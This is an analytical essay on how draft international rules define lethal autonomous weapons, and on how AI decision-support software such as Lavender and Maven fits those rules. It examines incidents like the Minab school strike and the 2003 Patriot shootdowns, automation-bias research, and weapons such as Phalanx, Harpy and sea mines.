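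A definition that names no technique depends on whether the weapon makes this comparison and then applies force, not on how engineers produced the score. Both missiles therefore fall under paragraph 25, and so does the mine if "identify" means matching an object to a profile. If the word requires more than a match, the mine and possibly both missiles would fall outside the paragraph.

The crew has chosen only a category of ship, so the exclusion for a specific target or group of targets doesn't apply. That exclusion is probably still in the adopted text, because the chair's statement on the last evening treated it as part of paragraph 25. If the crew picked out one frigate and fired at it, the exclusion would apply and neither missile would be in the class. An American statement to the GGE, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), makes the same point with an anti-tank missile, which is semi-autonomous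 when an operator has identified the tank but may count as autonomous when it loiters to find one.

Other wordings divide the three weapons differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes lethal autonomous weapons as using "computer algorithms" to identify targets. A mine with a simple electrical relay would not fit that description. It arguably would fit if its manufacturer replaced the relay with a microchip programmed to respond at the same threshold, even though the mine would sink the same ships.

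*So Just What Is a Killer Robot* infers that only a system with artificial intelligence could meet the 2011 wording of Britain's old test, which required the system to understand higher-level intent. The wording names no technique, but it sets a level of sophistication that probably no weapon then in service had reached. A drone that takes orders in ordinary language through a modern AI model might meet it, so more systems could qualify without any change in the text.

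| Rule | Magnetic mine | Hand-coded seeker | Neural-network seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 25, if "identify" means matching a profile | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Excluded by name | Covered | Covered |
| "Computer algorithms" | Depends on its circuit | Inside | Inside |
| A definition that requires machine learning | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| Britain's 2011 wording | Outside | Outside | Probably outside |
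| Duty to anticipate and limit effects in every attack | Applies | Applies | Applies |

The directive's scope clause, reproduced by CNAS (2023), includes guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", which covers both missiles. Its definition of an autonomous weapon also names no technique. Read literally, the definition could cover a mine, so the drafters excluded mines by name. The United States says it wrote the definition after surveying its own forces' practice, and that it describes weapons such as Aegis and Phalanx, which forces have used for decades. A definition that names no technique will usually cover old and simple devices like these. Governments that want to leave them out must add exceptions, which tend to name particular weapons.

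A definition that requires machine learning avoids this difficulty but is easy to evade. A manufacturer could train a neural network, identify which combinations of length, shape and heat it associates with warships, and load those combinations into the missile as fixed rules. The missile would contain no neural network, yet it might attack nearly the same ships and make many of the same mistakes. The drafters could cover any weapon developed using machine learning, but that might soon include almost every new weapon, whatever its seeker does.

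Under a role-based rule, a commander using any of the three weapons has to establish which ships use the strait, which of them the weapon might mistake for a warship, and how long the weapon will be active. The answers differ by weapon. The mine's mechanism is easy to understand, but a large ferry may set it off just as a warship would. A commander can read the hand-coded rules and see that a ferry of the wrong length would match. The network may make fewer mistakes than the hand-coded rules, but nobody can tell what they will be just by inspecting it, so the commander has to rely on tests in similar waters and weather.

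A weapon with more accurate software can still make more false matches if it patrols for longer, and a rule based on the type of software would not account for this. Suppose that one civilian ship of roughly the right size passes every hour, and that the hand-coded seeker wrongly matches 5% of such ships and the network 1%. The hand-coded seeker would make an average of 0.05 false matches in a one-hour patrol. If the commander trusts the network enough to let it patrol for ten hours, it would make an average of 0.1, twice as many.

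### References to technology in the drafts

None of the definitions produced since August 2024 by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems named a technique, but the group's December 2025 draft mentioned machine learning in its measures for human control. The draft would have required states to ensure that a system could not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Because of the word "including", the clause would also have covered a hand-coded routine that widened a missile's search area.

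The clause would have affected neural networks less than a casual reader might expect. Engineers normally train a network before they load it into a weapon, and they can then fix its settings so that it learns nothing during flight. A missile with such a network would comply as easily as one without. The clause was aimed at weapons that change their own limits after launch, and it would probably have been clearer without the example.

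Acheson reports that concerns were raised at an informal consultation in January 2026 about both the machine-learning phrase and the word "significantly". On 3 September the chair said that the text now used "material" throughout, because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" does not seem much more precise. In its statement on the clause the next evening, Türkiye referred to mission parameters but not to machine learning, so the statement does not show whether the machine-learning phrase remained in the text.

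Some provisions assumed a particular technology without naming it. The December draft asked states to reduce unintended bias, "including bias in data sets", which makes little sense for a magnetic mine. The July 2026 draft of the elements also required systems to be explainable, which matters mostly for trained networks. These provisions dealt with real problems, so removing every such reference to keep the rules neutral would make them less useful.

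The group also disagreed about referring to technology in its general statement on IHL. The December draft said that IHL governs weapons of the past, present and future and therefore applies "regardless of the technology used". According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair removed the reference to technology from what had become paragraph 27. He explained that not all rules apply equally, since some concern specific weapon systems and are irrelevant outside that context.

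He was right about individual rules. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, is part of IHL but does not apply to mines. The December sentence was also right if it meant only that IHL as a whole covers every weapon. IHL as a whole stays neutral as technology changes, although some of its rules name a technology and only the general ones treat all means of attack the same. Deleting the sentence probably changes little in law, but it would have been useful against any government claiming that existing law does not cover some novel weapon.

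### Whether duties on people age better

The commander's duty applied to all three weapons in the strait without any change of wording, which supports the idea that duties on people outlast definitions of machines. But a rule can require less of people over time even if its wording stays the same.

The word "appropriate" makes a standard quite likely to weaken as machines improve. In its 2024 submission, the United States expected that as autonomous functions improve, forces would find more situations in which using them is more appropriate than manual control. Its examples were defensive systems that hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, and an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. These are sensible uses of automation. But if what counts as "appropriate" always changes to match the best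 available machine, the standard could eventually require very little of a commander, without any government voting to weaken it. An outdated definition is easier to spot, because somebody is likely to notice that a worrying new weapon falls outside it.

Drafters could guard against this with fixed limits, such as a maximum flight time without human review. But a limit that seems reasonable in 2028 may look arbitrary by 2045, just as the four-kilogram limit in the cluster munitions treaty could prevent a better design.

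Critics of role-based rules also point out that a duty needs a trigger, a condition that determines when somebody owes it. This is not much of a problem for a general duty. Drafters can use the word "attack", which Additional Protocol I has defined since 1977 as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence, without reference to particular equipment. The objection is stronger against specific duties, such as setting a search area or capping the number of autonomous engagements. Requiring these of a soldier with a rifle would be pointless, so they need a narrower trigger. If drafters use the definition in paragraph 25, the duties will share all its uncertainties.

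The draft articles that the United States and its partners proposed in 2023 suggest a different trigger, a combatant's "reliance on autonomous functions to identify, select, or engage targets". That reliance must be in good faith and show due diligence. Whether it is lawful may depend on how well the function should perform, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is. This trigger is an improvement because it is something a person does, but "autonomous functions" still needs a definition, since a lawyer could reasonably doubt that a magnetic mine has any.

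Drafters could avoid that phrase too by applying the extra duties whenever the person who activates a weapon does not know which object it will strike. The mine and both circling missiles would meet this condition, whatever their technology, but a shell aimed at a known position would not. Disputes would remain, for instance over a homing missile that might lock on to the ship beside the intended one, but they would be more about the facts of an attack than the design of a seeker.

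This trigger would miss cases, though, in which a commander knows exactly which building a missile will strike but not why software put that building on the target list.

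## When software recommends the target and a person fires

Armed forces use the term decision-support system for software that recommends or ranks targets but does not apply force. An officer reads the recommendation and decides whether to attack. A separate weapon carries out any attack, and it may be an ordinary missile with no autonomy.

### From sensor data to a strike

Suppose a headquarters is looking for rocket launchers that the enemy moves every few hours. Drones, satellites and radars supply images and signals, and intelligence staff add intercepted calls and older reports. The software puts this on one map, compares each object with the launchers in its training data, and gives each candidate a score. It drops the candidates below a threshold and ranks the rest by importance and by how soon a unit could strike them. An officer sees a short list, perhaps with a suggested munition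 for each entry, and accepts or rejects each target. An aircraft crew or a missile battery then receives the order.

When the targets are people, the software may match habits instead of shapes. It can mark someone because data on their daily routine resembles data on people the military already suspects.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare the two kinds of system for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An autonomous weapon works only while forces are carrying out an attack, whereas decision-support systems can also help staff draw up target lists beforehand and assess the damage afterwards. The systems also differ in how the individual target is selected. With the radar-hunting munition, people choose a type of target and the machine finds the individual one, while a decision-support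 system often proposes the individual target and a person decides whether to attack it.

The threshold matters more than it might seem to. Take an invented district with 100,000 phone users, of whom 2,000 are fighters and the rest civilians. If the software flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians, its list will contain 1,800 fighters and 980 civilians. The share of wrong recommendations is

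980 / (1,800 + 980) ≈ 35%

even though the software is right about 99 civilians in every 100. With a higher threshold, it might flag 60% of the fighters and 0.1% of the civilians. The wrong share would then fall to about 8%, but the list would miss 600 more fighters. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore making a decision about civilian lives before any reviewer has looked at a single name.

### Why the definition leaves it out

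A decision-support system falls outside paragraph 25 of the September 2026 elements because it doesn't engage targets itself and a person intervenes before any weapon fires. The person's intervention is probably the more important reason. Because paragraph 25 uses the word "combination", a lawyer could treat the software and the missile battery it serves as one system, and then only the person's approval would keep that system outside the paragraph.

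The GGE's August 2024 draft would have covered AI-enabled decision support, but a 2025 SIPRI commentary concluded that the rolling text then in circulation would not.

The boundary is less firm in practice. Blanchard and Bruun describe experimental programmes that connect recommendation software to fire-control systems, so that the software can cue a weapon automatically for its user. If the crew could also switch off the approval step, the combined system would probably fall into the class because of the words "capable of". Blanchard and Bruun also warn that decision support can effectively become an autonomous weapon if the operator passively approves its recommendations.

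A lawyer applying a role-based rule would first ask what the officer saw besides the score, how long they had to look at it, and whether they could realistically have refused. Existing law supports some of these questions, because the duty to verify a target applies no matter how the officer received the target. A general duty of human control would add to existing law in this case, but the September elements do not.

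It is also unclear whether states must put the software through legal review. Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC thinks they must if the software is part of a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. States have not yet addressed the question systematically.

### Habsora and Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza brought these systems to wide public attention. The Israeli military has said publicly that it uses Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", to produce target recommendations quickly for its analysts. Habsora mainly recommends buildings as targets. A person still gives formal approval, but Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that the military set up the system to move quickly from recommendation to attack.

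Most of what outsiders know about the use of Lavender, which marks people as potential targets, comes from anonymous testimony. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said that early in the war reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the military knew that about one marking in ten was wrong. The magazine also described a tool called "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly used phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reached a particular place.

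The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Because the directives only show what analysts were told to do, they do not fully answer officers' accounts of what they did in practice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. They make this point in a footnote and give no review times, so the dispute remains open. The Brennan Center, an American legal policy institute, cites media investigations that found Israeli forces did too little to corroborate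 AI-recommended targets.

The two explanations suggest different rules. A longer minimum review might help if reviewers had 20 seconds. But if commanders accepted a low confidence level, they made the important decision before any reviewer saw a name, and a rule about the person who approves each strike would not cover it.

### Project Maven and the war with Iran

The American record contains more official statements, though many details still come from unnamed sources. Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme for finding objects in drone video. Its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines many kinds of data. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq.

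*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an early use of the U.S. military's Maven software, in the October 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle near the compound that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said the three were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected the claim of civilian harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

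According to Barakat, the software was right about the vehicle, which was there. What the commander knew about the people inside remains an open question. A system-based rule would not help here because a person ordered the strike, and a rule requiring only human approval would count that order as compliance.

In early 2024, after attacks in Iraq, the military said publicly for the first time that Maven had helped identify the targets of particular strikes, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. Air Force Times gives accuracy figures from the same year of about 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts, with Maven falling below 30% in bad conditions. The Brennan Center applies the 60% more narrowly, to recognising a tank in good weather. These figures are too old to be a reliable measure of the system that American forces used in 2026.

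Maven was used on a much larger scale in that year's war with Iran. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. He said it also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to attack and with which munitions. Stanley spoke on the record, but at a conference held by Maven's manufacturer.

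O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month. Such numbers invite the conclusion that nobody can have checked the targets properly. But the average time for each review depends on how many teams share the work:

time per target = teams × hours available / targets

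One team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have less than 90 seconds for each, while 50 teams sharing the work would have 72 minutes. Staff may also have reviewed many of the targets long before the war. The number of strikes is therefore not enough to establish how much time operators had to review each target. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that they have extremely little time, which may well be true.

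### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead. US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, declined to say whether AI had a role. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

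The explanations so far come mostly from unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* relays a *New York Times* report that investigators were likely to blame old information about the site. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share data.

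Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They said the compound would have been on a list American forces had built over decades, and that reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. O'Connor, however, cites media reports that include over-reliance on AI among the causes. The accounts largely agree about the outdated information but disagree about AI, whose role in the strike remains unproven.

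The strike was almost certainly outside the class in paragraph 25. Gizmodo identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, and people had apparently chosen the site in advance. If Albergotti's sources are right, several people had also reviewed the target. The later reviewers had little reason to doubt it, because they relied on the same outdated information as the people who put it on the list.

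Albergotti argues that AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, since software can compare new satellite images with old ones and search public records for a school. This is a fair argument for decision support. But software that only speeds up existing work will speed up its errors too, as Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

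### An experiment on deference to software

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than it deserves. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues tested for both in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey by Horowitz and Kahn of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

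Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they saw ten partly obscured aircraft for seven or ten seconds each. They gave an answer and then usually received a recommendation, which they could accept or ignore. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that source was well tested, and whether the recommendation was right.

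| Result | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Its 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the comparison group. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower.

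This is encouraging for armed forces, but the civilians were a weak benchmark. They scored 52% in practice, which is barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but that is not enough to establish that military training made the difference. The cadets also took part three years later than the civilians, when people were more used to AI. The figures for correct advice that people ignored are harder to interpret, because those people may have been confident in their first answer.

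Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst made almost no difference. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be deference to any adviser with good credentials.

The order of events probably matters most for targeting. Participants in the experiment committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer with a ranked list sees the recommendation first. No lives depended on the participants' answers, and no commander was waiting for more targets. The experiment may well understate how often a tired reviewer would accept a bad recommendation.

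More accurate software won't necessarily reduce automation-bias errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more of these errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully.

### Whether to regulate decision support with autonomous weapons

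Several scholars think the Geneva talks have focused on the wrong systems, or at least on too few. Dorsey and Bo note that decision support has received comparatively little attention (*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, 2025). Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez calls using it to select and engage targets even more worrying than using it to gather intelligence (*The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2024).

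Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, recommend working on human judgement across both decision support and weapons, possibly through legally binding norms. This is close to a general rule on the human role.

Blanchard and Bruun say states could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process for it, or deal with it only as part of broader work on military AI. They think the evidence could justify any of these options, and recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed.

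If the existing talks also covered software that recommends targets, delegations could draw on a decade of argument about human control. Supporters can also point to the words "in the area of" in the GGE's mandate, which seem to cover more than the weapons themselves. But the SIPRI commentary warned that this could reopen the definition and force the group to start over. The group has too few meeting days to do that.

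The case for separate rules rests partly on responsibility. When a person decides on each attack, investigators at least know whose decision to examine, and the law on commanders and operators needs little adaptation. Decision support also raises issues that the Geneva talks have mostly not addressed, such as the mass surveillance that supplies its data and the human rights law that governs that surveillance. Much of the software is used for supplies and maintenance and has nothing to do with targeting.

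Drafters could narrow the subject by regulating only software that nominates or recommends targets, which *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) separates from software that processes intelligence. This would leave out software used by supply officers. It would be harder to stop a system from moving between two sets of rules. The Patriot air-defence system, for example, has both a manual and an automatic firing mode, so Blanchard and Bruun's warning about overlapping and contradictory regimes applies to existing weapons.

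Some voluntary commitments already cover both kinds of system. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a US-led political declaration on military AI by October 2024. Under the declaration, states should train people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' limits and to reduce automation bias. The GGE's May 2025 text also included measures against automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons.

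Separate talks are probably more realistic for detailed rules on data and software. They would work better if both instruments described the human duty in the same words, so that adding or removing an approval step did not change what the officer had to do.

### Approval without judgement

Rules about the human role cover decision-support software, but they do not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a rule requires a person to approve every attack. In the invented district, the software put 980 civilians on its list at the lower threshold. The army complies with the rule whether reviewers reject nine in ten of those entries, which leaves 98 civilians on the list, or only one in ten, which leaves 882.

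Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough as AI does more of the work of identifying targets and leaves people less time to intervene, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that people may delegate too much of their thinking to a machine, even when other evidence contradicts it.

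A better rule than a minimum review time would require reviewers to check a recommendation against information that neither the software nor earlier analysts had used and, where time allows, to record their own view before seeing the score. A minimum review time would have some value, but it would not have saved the school in Minab if the reviewers had spent the extra minutes looking at the same old file. They needed a recent image or another source that did not come from the original target list.

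Reviewers would also need to know roughly how often the system is wrong in similar conditions, and to be free to refuse a target without justifying each refusal to a commander who wants more. Meeting these requirements takes time, and a rocket launcher may move while an officer looks for a second source. An army could reasonably accept a quicker check for a launcher in open desert than for a man in an apartment block.

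The rule also shouldn't treat every decision to overrule the software as good judgement. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A duty to exercise judgement has to include seriously considering any software output that weighs against firing.

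A rule about approval covers only the last person in the process, which is its largest gap. Other people chose the threshold, decided how many targets headquarters wanted each day, and left the database out of date before a junior officer received a long list and a short deadline. If the duty applies only to that officer, those people can point to the officer's signature and say that a human was in control.

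## Which weapons already in service each rule would cover

Since the 1980s, air-defence crews have approved targets chosen by a machine or let the machine fire by itself. Many of the governments negotiating in Geneva own such weapons, so their arguments over definitions are often about their own equipment.

The best-known count is Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (SIPRI, 2017). Their dataset contained 381 military systems with some autonomous function. They found 49 weapons then in service that could detect and attack targets without human intervention, and at least 89 countries that owned automatic air-defence systems. These figures are nine years old, and the weapon totals count models, not individual weapons. Later counts are narrower, such as Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts's 2023 catalogue of 24 types of loitering munition. Auterion's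 July 2025 announcement that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits for strike drones gives some idea of the quantities now involved.

### Six weapons under both rules

The table below assumes that the adopted paragraph 25 kept its exclusion for a specific target or group of targets. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair interpreted this exclusion on 4 September 2026 as requiring that the attackers determine the group themselves, for instance by picking out a particular formation. If they set only a category and the system finds its own targets within it, the weapon stays in the class.

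| Weapon | What it does after activation | Fits the main sentence of paragraph 25? | Does the exclusion remove it? | What its users would owe under a role-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Searches, tracks, judges the threat and fires | Yes | No | Use the mode only when the threat justifies it, keep friendly aircraft clear, be ready to stop |
| Patriot, automatic mode | Classifies aircraft and missiles, then launches at those it rates as threats | Yes | No | Know its typical errors, stay in contact with other units, choose the mode to suit the threat |
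| Anti-radiation missile fired at a known radar | Homes on that radar's signal | Doubtful | Yes | Verify the radar, consider where the missile goes if the radar falls silent |
| Harpy | Searches an area and dives on any signal that matches its library | Yes | No | Find out what else in the area emits, limit the area and flight time |
| Mine | Waits, then explodes when something triggers its sensor | Disputed | No | Choose the place, the sensor setting and how long the mine stays active |
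| Drone with a target lock | Follows the object its pilot marked, and hits it | Probably not, unless it can also search | Yes | Identify the object before locking, know what the drone does if it loses the lock |

These entries describe typical use. Crews can use several of the weapons in other ways, and some of the answers then change.

### Phalanx and the meaning of "select"

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from missiles and aircraft at close range. The US Navy developed it, and more than 20 other states have since adopted it. According to Sari, once the crew has switched on the automatic mode, the gun searches for and detects targets, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, with no operator input during the engagement. That covers all three functions in paragraph 25. Most of its targets are uncrewed, but it can also fire at crewed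 aircraft, so it can cause loss of life.

In June 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft during an exercise in the Pacific. The aircraft was towing the target that the ship was supposed to shoot at. Its two crew members ejected.

The accident is hard to reconcile with Britain's 2018 position that Phalanx detects targets but does not select them. In Britain's view, machines could take over detection without raising the concerns that selection might. But the *Yūgiri*'s gun had two objects in front of it and fired at the wrong one, which most people would call selecting a target. A British lawyer could reply that the gun merely applied its settings, but so do the Harpy and every other weapon that compares a sensor reading with a stored profile. That argument would therefore leave almost nothing in the class.

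American diplomats, by contrast, listed defensive systems of this kind, which "select and engage enemy projectiles", among the benefits of autonomy, according to Lawfare, an American website on national security law. The two allies disagreed about whether to call the gun autonomous, but not about how it works.

Britain's position has probably softened since. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) welcomed some flexibility in the British defence ministry's concept note of that May, and credited it to persistent pressure from civil society and members of parliament. The United Kingdom's statement to the GGE, *Characterization of LAWS*, warned that definitions risk "drawing arbitrary lines" that do not address compliance with IHL. In the last week of the 2026 talks, Britain asked the chair to keep the word "can" in the main sentence, which makes that sentence a test of capability. Phalanx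 meets the test unless Britain still reads "select" as it did in 2018.

Under a role-based rule, the crew does most of its work before the gun fires. Someone has to decide when the threat justifies the automatic mode and keep friendly aircraft out of the gun's path. Investigators blamed the 1996 accident on the ship's gunnery officer, who had ordered fire too early, and they did not need to decide whether the gun had selected a target.

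### Missiles and drones that attack a target someone has chosen

An anti-radiation missile homes on a radar's emissions, and one fired at a radar that staff have already identified makes no choice between targets. Some missiles lock on only after launch. In *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a September 2025 working paper that Sari quotes, the United States argued that operators generally fire such a missile when they expect it to find the target they intend to strike.

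In April 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, an anti-radiation missile aimed at a Yugoslav radar went astray and hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, in neighbouring Bulgaria, killing nobody. Paragraph 25 would not have covered that missile, because the attackers had determined a specific target. A lawyer applying a role-based rule would ask whether the attackers had considered what the missile would do if the radar stopped transmitting near an inhabited area.

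*US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) sorted uses of autonomy by what the commander knew, which is already close to sorting weapons by the human role. In the first scenario, autonomous functions help to strike a target the commander already intends to hit. In the second, they inform the commander's choice of targets. In the third, they select and engage specific targets that the commander "did not know of" when activating the weapon. The missile fired at a known radar belongs in the first scenario and the Harpy in the third.

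Drones with a target lock are the newest weapons in the table and probably the most numerous, apart from mines. The pilot flies the drone by video and marks an object on the screen. The software then follows that object from one image to the next and steers towards it, so jamming the radio link no longer stops the attack. At 20 metres per second, for example, a drone takes 25 seconds to cover the last 500 metres.

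If the software can only follow what the pilot has marked, the drone cannot select a target and does not fit the main sentence. If the software can also search for targets, the drone does fit, but the exclusion should still remove it when the pilot has picked the target. Norway gave the narrowest account of that exclusion on 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript. On Norway's account, the exclusion would cover one highly individualised target, such as a vehicle with a certain licence plate, or one group together in space and time, such as a convoy of tanks on a particular road. Norway thought three named enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would fall outside the exclusion, even though a person had chosen each of them. That result seems odd, because a commander who names three individuals has decided more about the attack than one who points at a convoy.

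The lock can fail. If two similar trucks pass each other, the software may start to follow the second one, and the pilot may no longer have a link to correct it. The drone would then hit a truck nobody chose, but a lawyer would probably still treat the drone as outside the class, since the pilot determined a specific target. Under a role-based rule, the pilot, or whoever wrote the pilot's instructions, would have to know how often the lock fails in traffic.

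Circumstances are more of a concern if a weapon could lie dormant for weeks with a specific target in its memory than if a lock lasts 25 seconds, because they have more time to change. To deal with such dormant weapons, the chair proposed on 31 August that the exclusion should apply only if the attackers had also determined the "moment of engagement". Britain preferred to refer to the circumstances of engagement, and the United States to the timing of the attack.

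Israel wanted to delete the addition. It said the essential question was who determines the target, not exactly when the weapon carries out that decision. Singapore observed that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack in advance, because the operator can't control the weather or the enemy. It suggested "anticipated circumstances" instead. Singapore's version is the most workable, but it would turn part of the definition into a duty of care. It is uncertain which of these phrases, if any, reached the adopted text.

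### Harpy and the problem of mines

The Israeli-made Harpy is a real example of the radar-hunting munition. Its crew chooses only a search area and a category of target, so the exclusion does not apply. If paragraph 25 were read to leave out the Harpy, it would cover almost no weapon now in service.

The Turkish Kargu-2 is harder to classify from the outside. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces in Libya had used such munitions against retreating troops in March 2020, and described a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari points out that the panel's account does not establish that the munition carried out the earlier stages of targeting, such as developing and formally validating a target. Paragraph 25 does not require those stages, only that the munition find and match a target. The account also leaves open whether the operators used the capability in any particular attack.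 That would not affect the munition's status under a capability test, but anyone judging whether the operators had done their duty would need to know.

Mines meet part of the definition, because they act long after the person who laid them has left, and that person has not determined a specific target. Sari leaves mines out because they react passively, typically applying no discriminating criteria and making no comparative choice. The American working paper argues instead that it "makes sense" to keep them out of the definition because the CCW's amended protocol on mines and booby-traps already provides a sound legal framework.

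Neither reason applies to every mine. The American CAPTOR, which the navy has since retired, was a capsule moored on the seabed that used sound to detect submarines and distinguish them from surface ships. It released a torpedo when it detected a suitable target, so it discriminated between candidates much as the Harpy does. The amended protocol expressly excludes anti-ship mines at sea. Older law covers some of those, but the main treaty on them dates from 1907 and deals with mines that explode on contact. A state that wanted to keep a modern sea mine out of paragraph 25 would therefore have to rely mostly on the group's understanding that mines are for other bodies to deal with.

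China relied on that understanding when it opposed the chair's wording on the moment of engagement. It said that weapons capable of passive activation have existed since the First World War, that their operators cannot know the exact moment of engagement, and that the new phrase would bring a large number of "non-autonomous weapons" into the class. The objection is slightly misplaced, because the phrase limited only the exclusion, and a mine that falls outside the main sentence does not need the exclusion. But it shows how strongly some delegations wanted to settle the treatment of existing weapons before agreeing to the wording.

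A role-based rule would matter most when people choose where to lay mines and how long to keep them active. Nobody can reconsider each explosion, so the people laying a mine have to make the judgement for the whole period it stays active. That may be possible for a week in a narrow channel that the enemy has closed to merchant ships, but it may not be possible for even an hour on a busy trade route.

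### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks everything in its field of view, and its software classifies each object by features such as speed, height and flight path. In one mode, the crew must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches at anything it classifies as a threat unless the crew stops it.

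During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The British board of inquiry found several causes in its 2004 report. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too general because they were based on missiles available worldwide instead of the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a poor picture of the airspace. The crew had also learned in training to react quickly and trust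 the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On 2 April a Patriot battery near Karbala shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the officer in charge ordered the battery to ready its launchers but did not order it to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

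Between the two shootings, the pilot of an American F-16 concluded that an enemy radar was tracking the aircraft and fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. It attacked the target the pilot had selected, and the exclusion in paragraph 25 removes attacks of that kind from the class.

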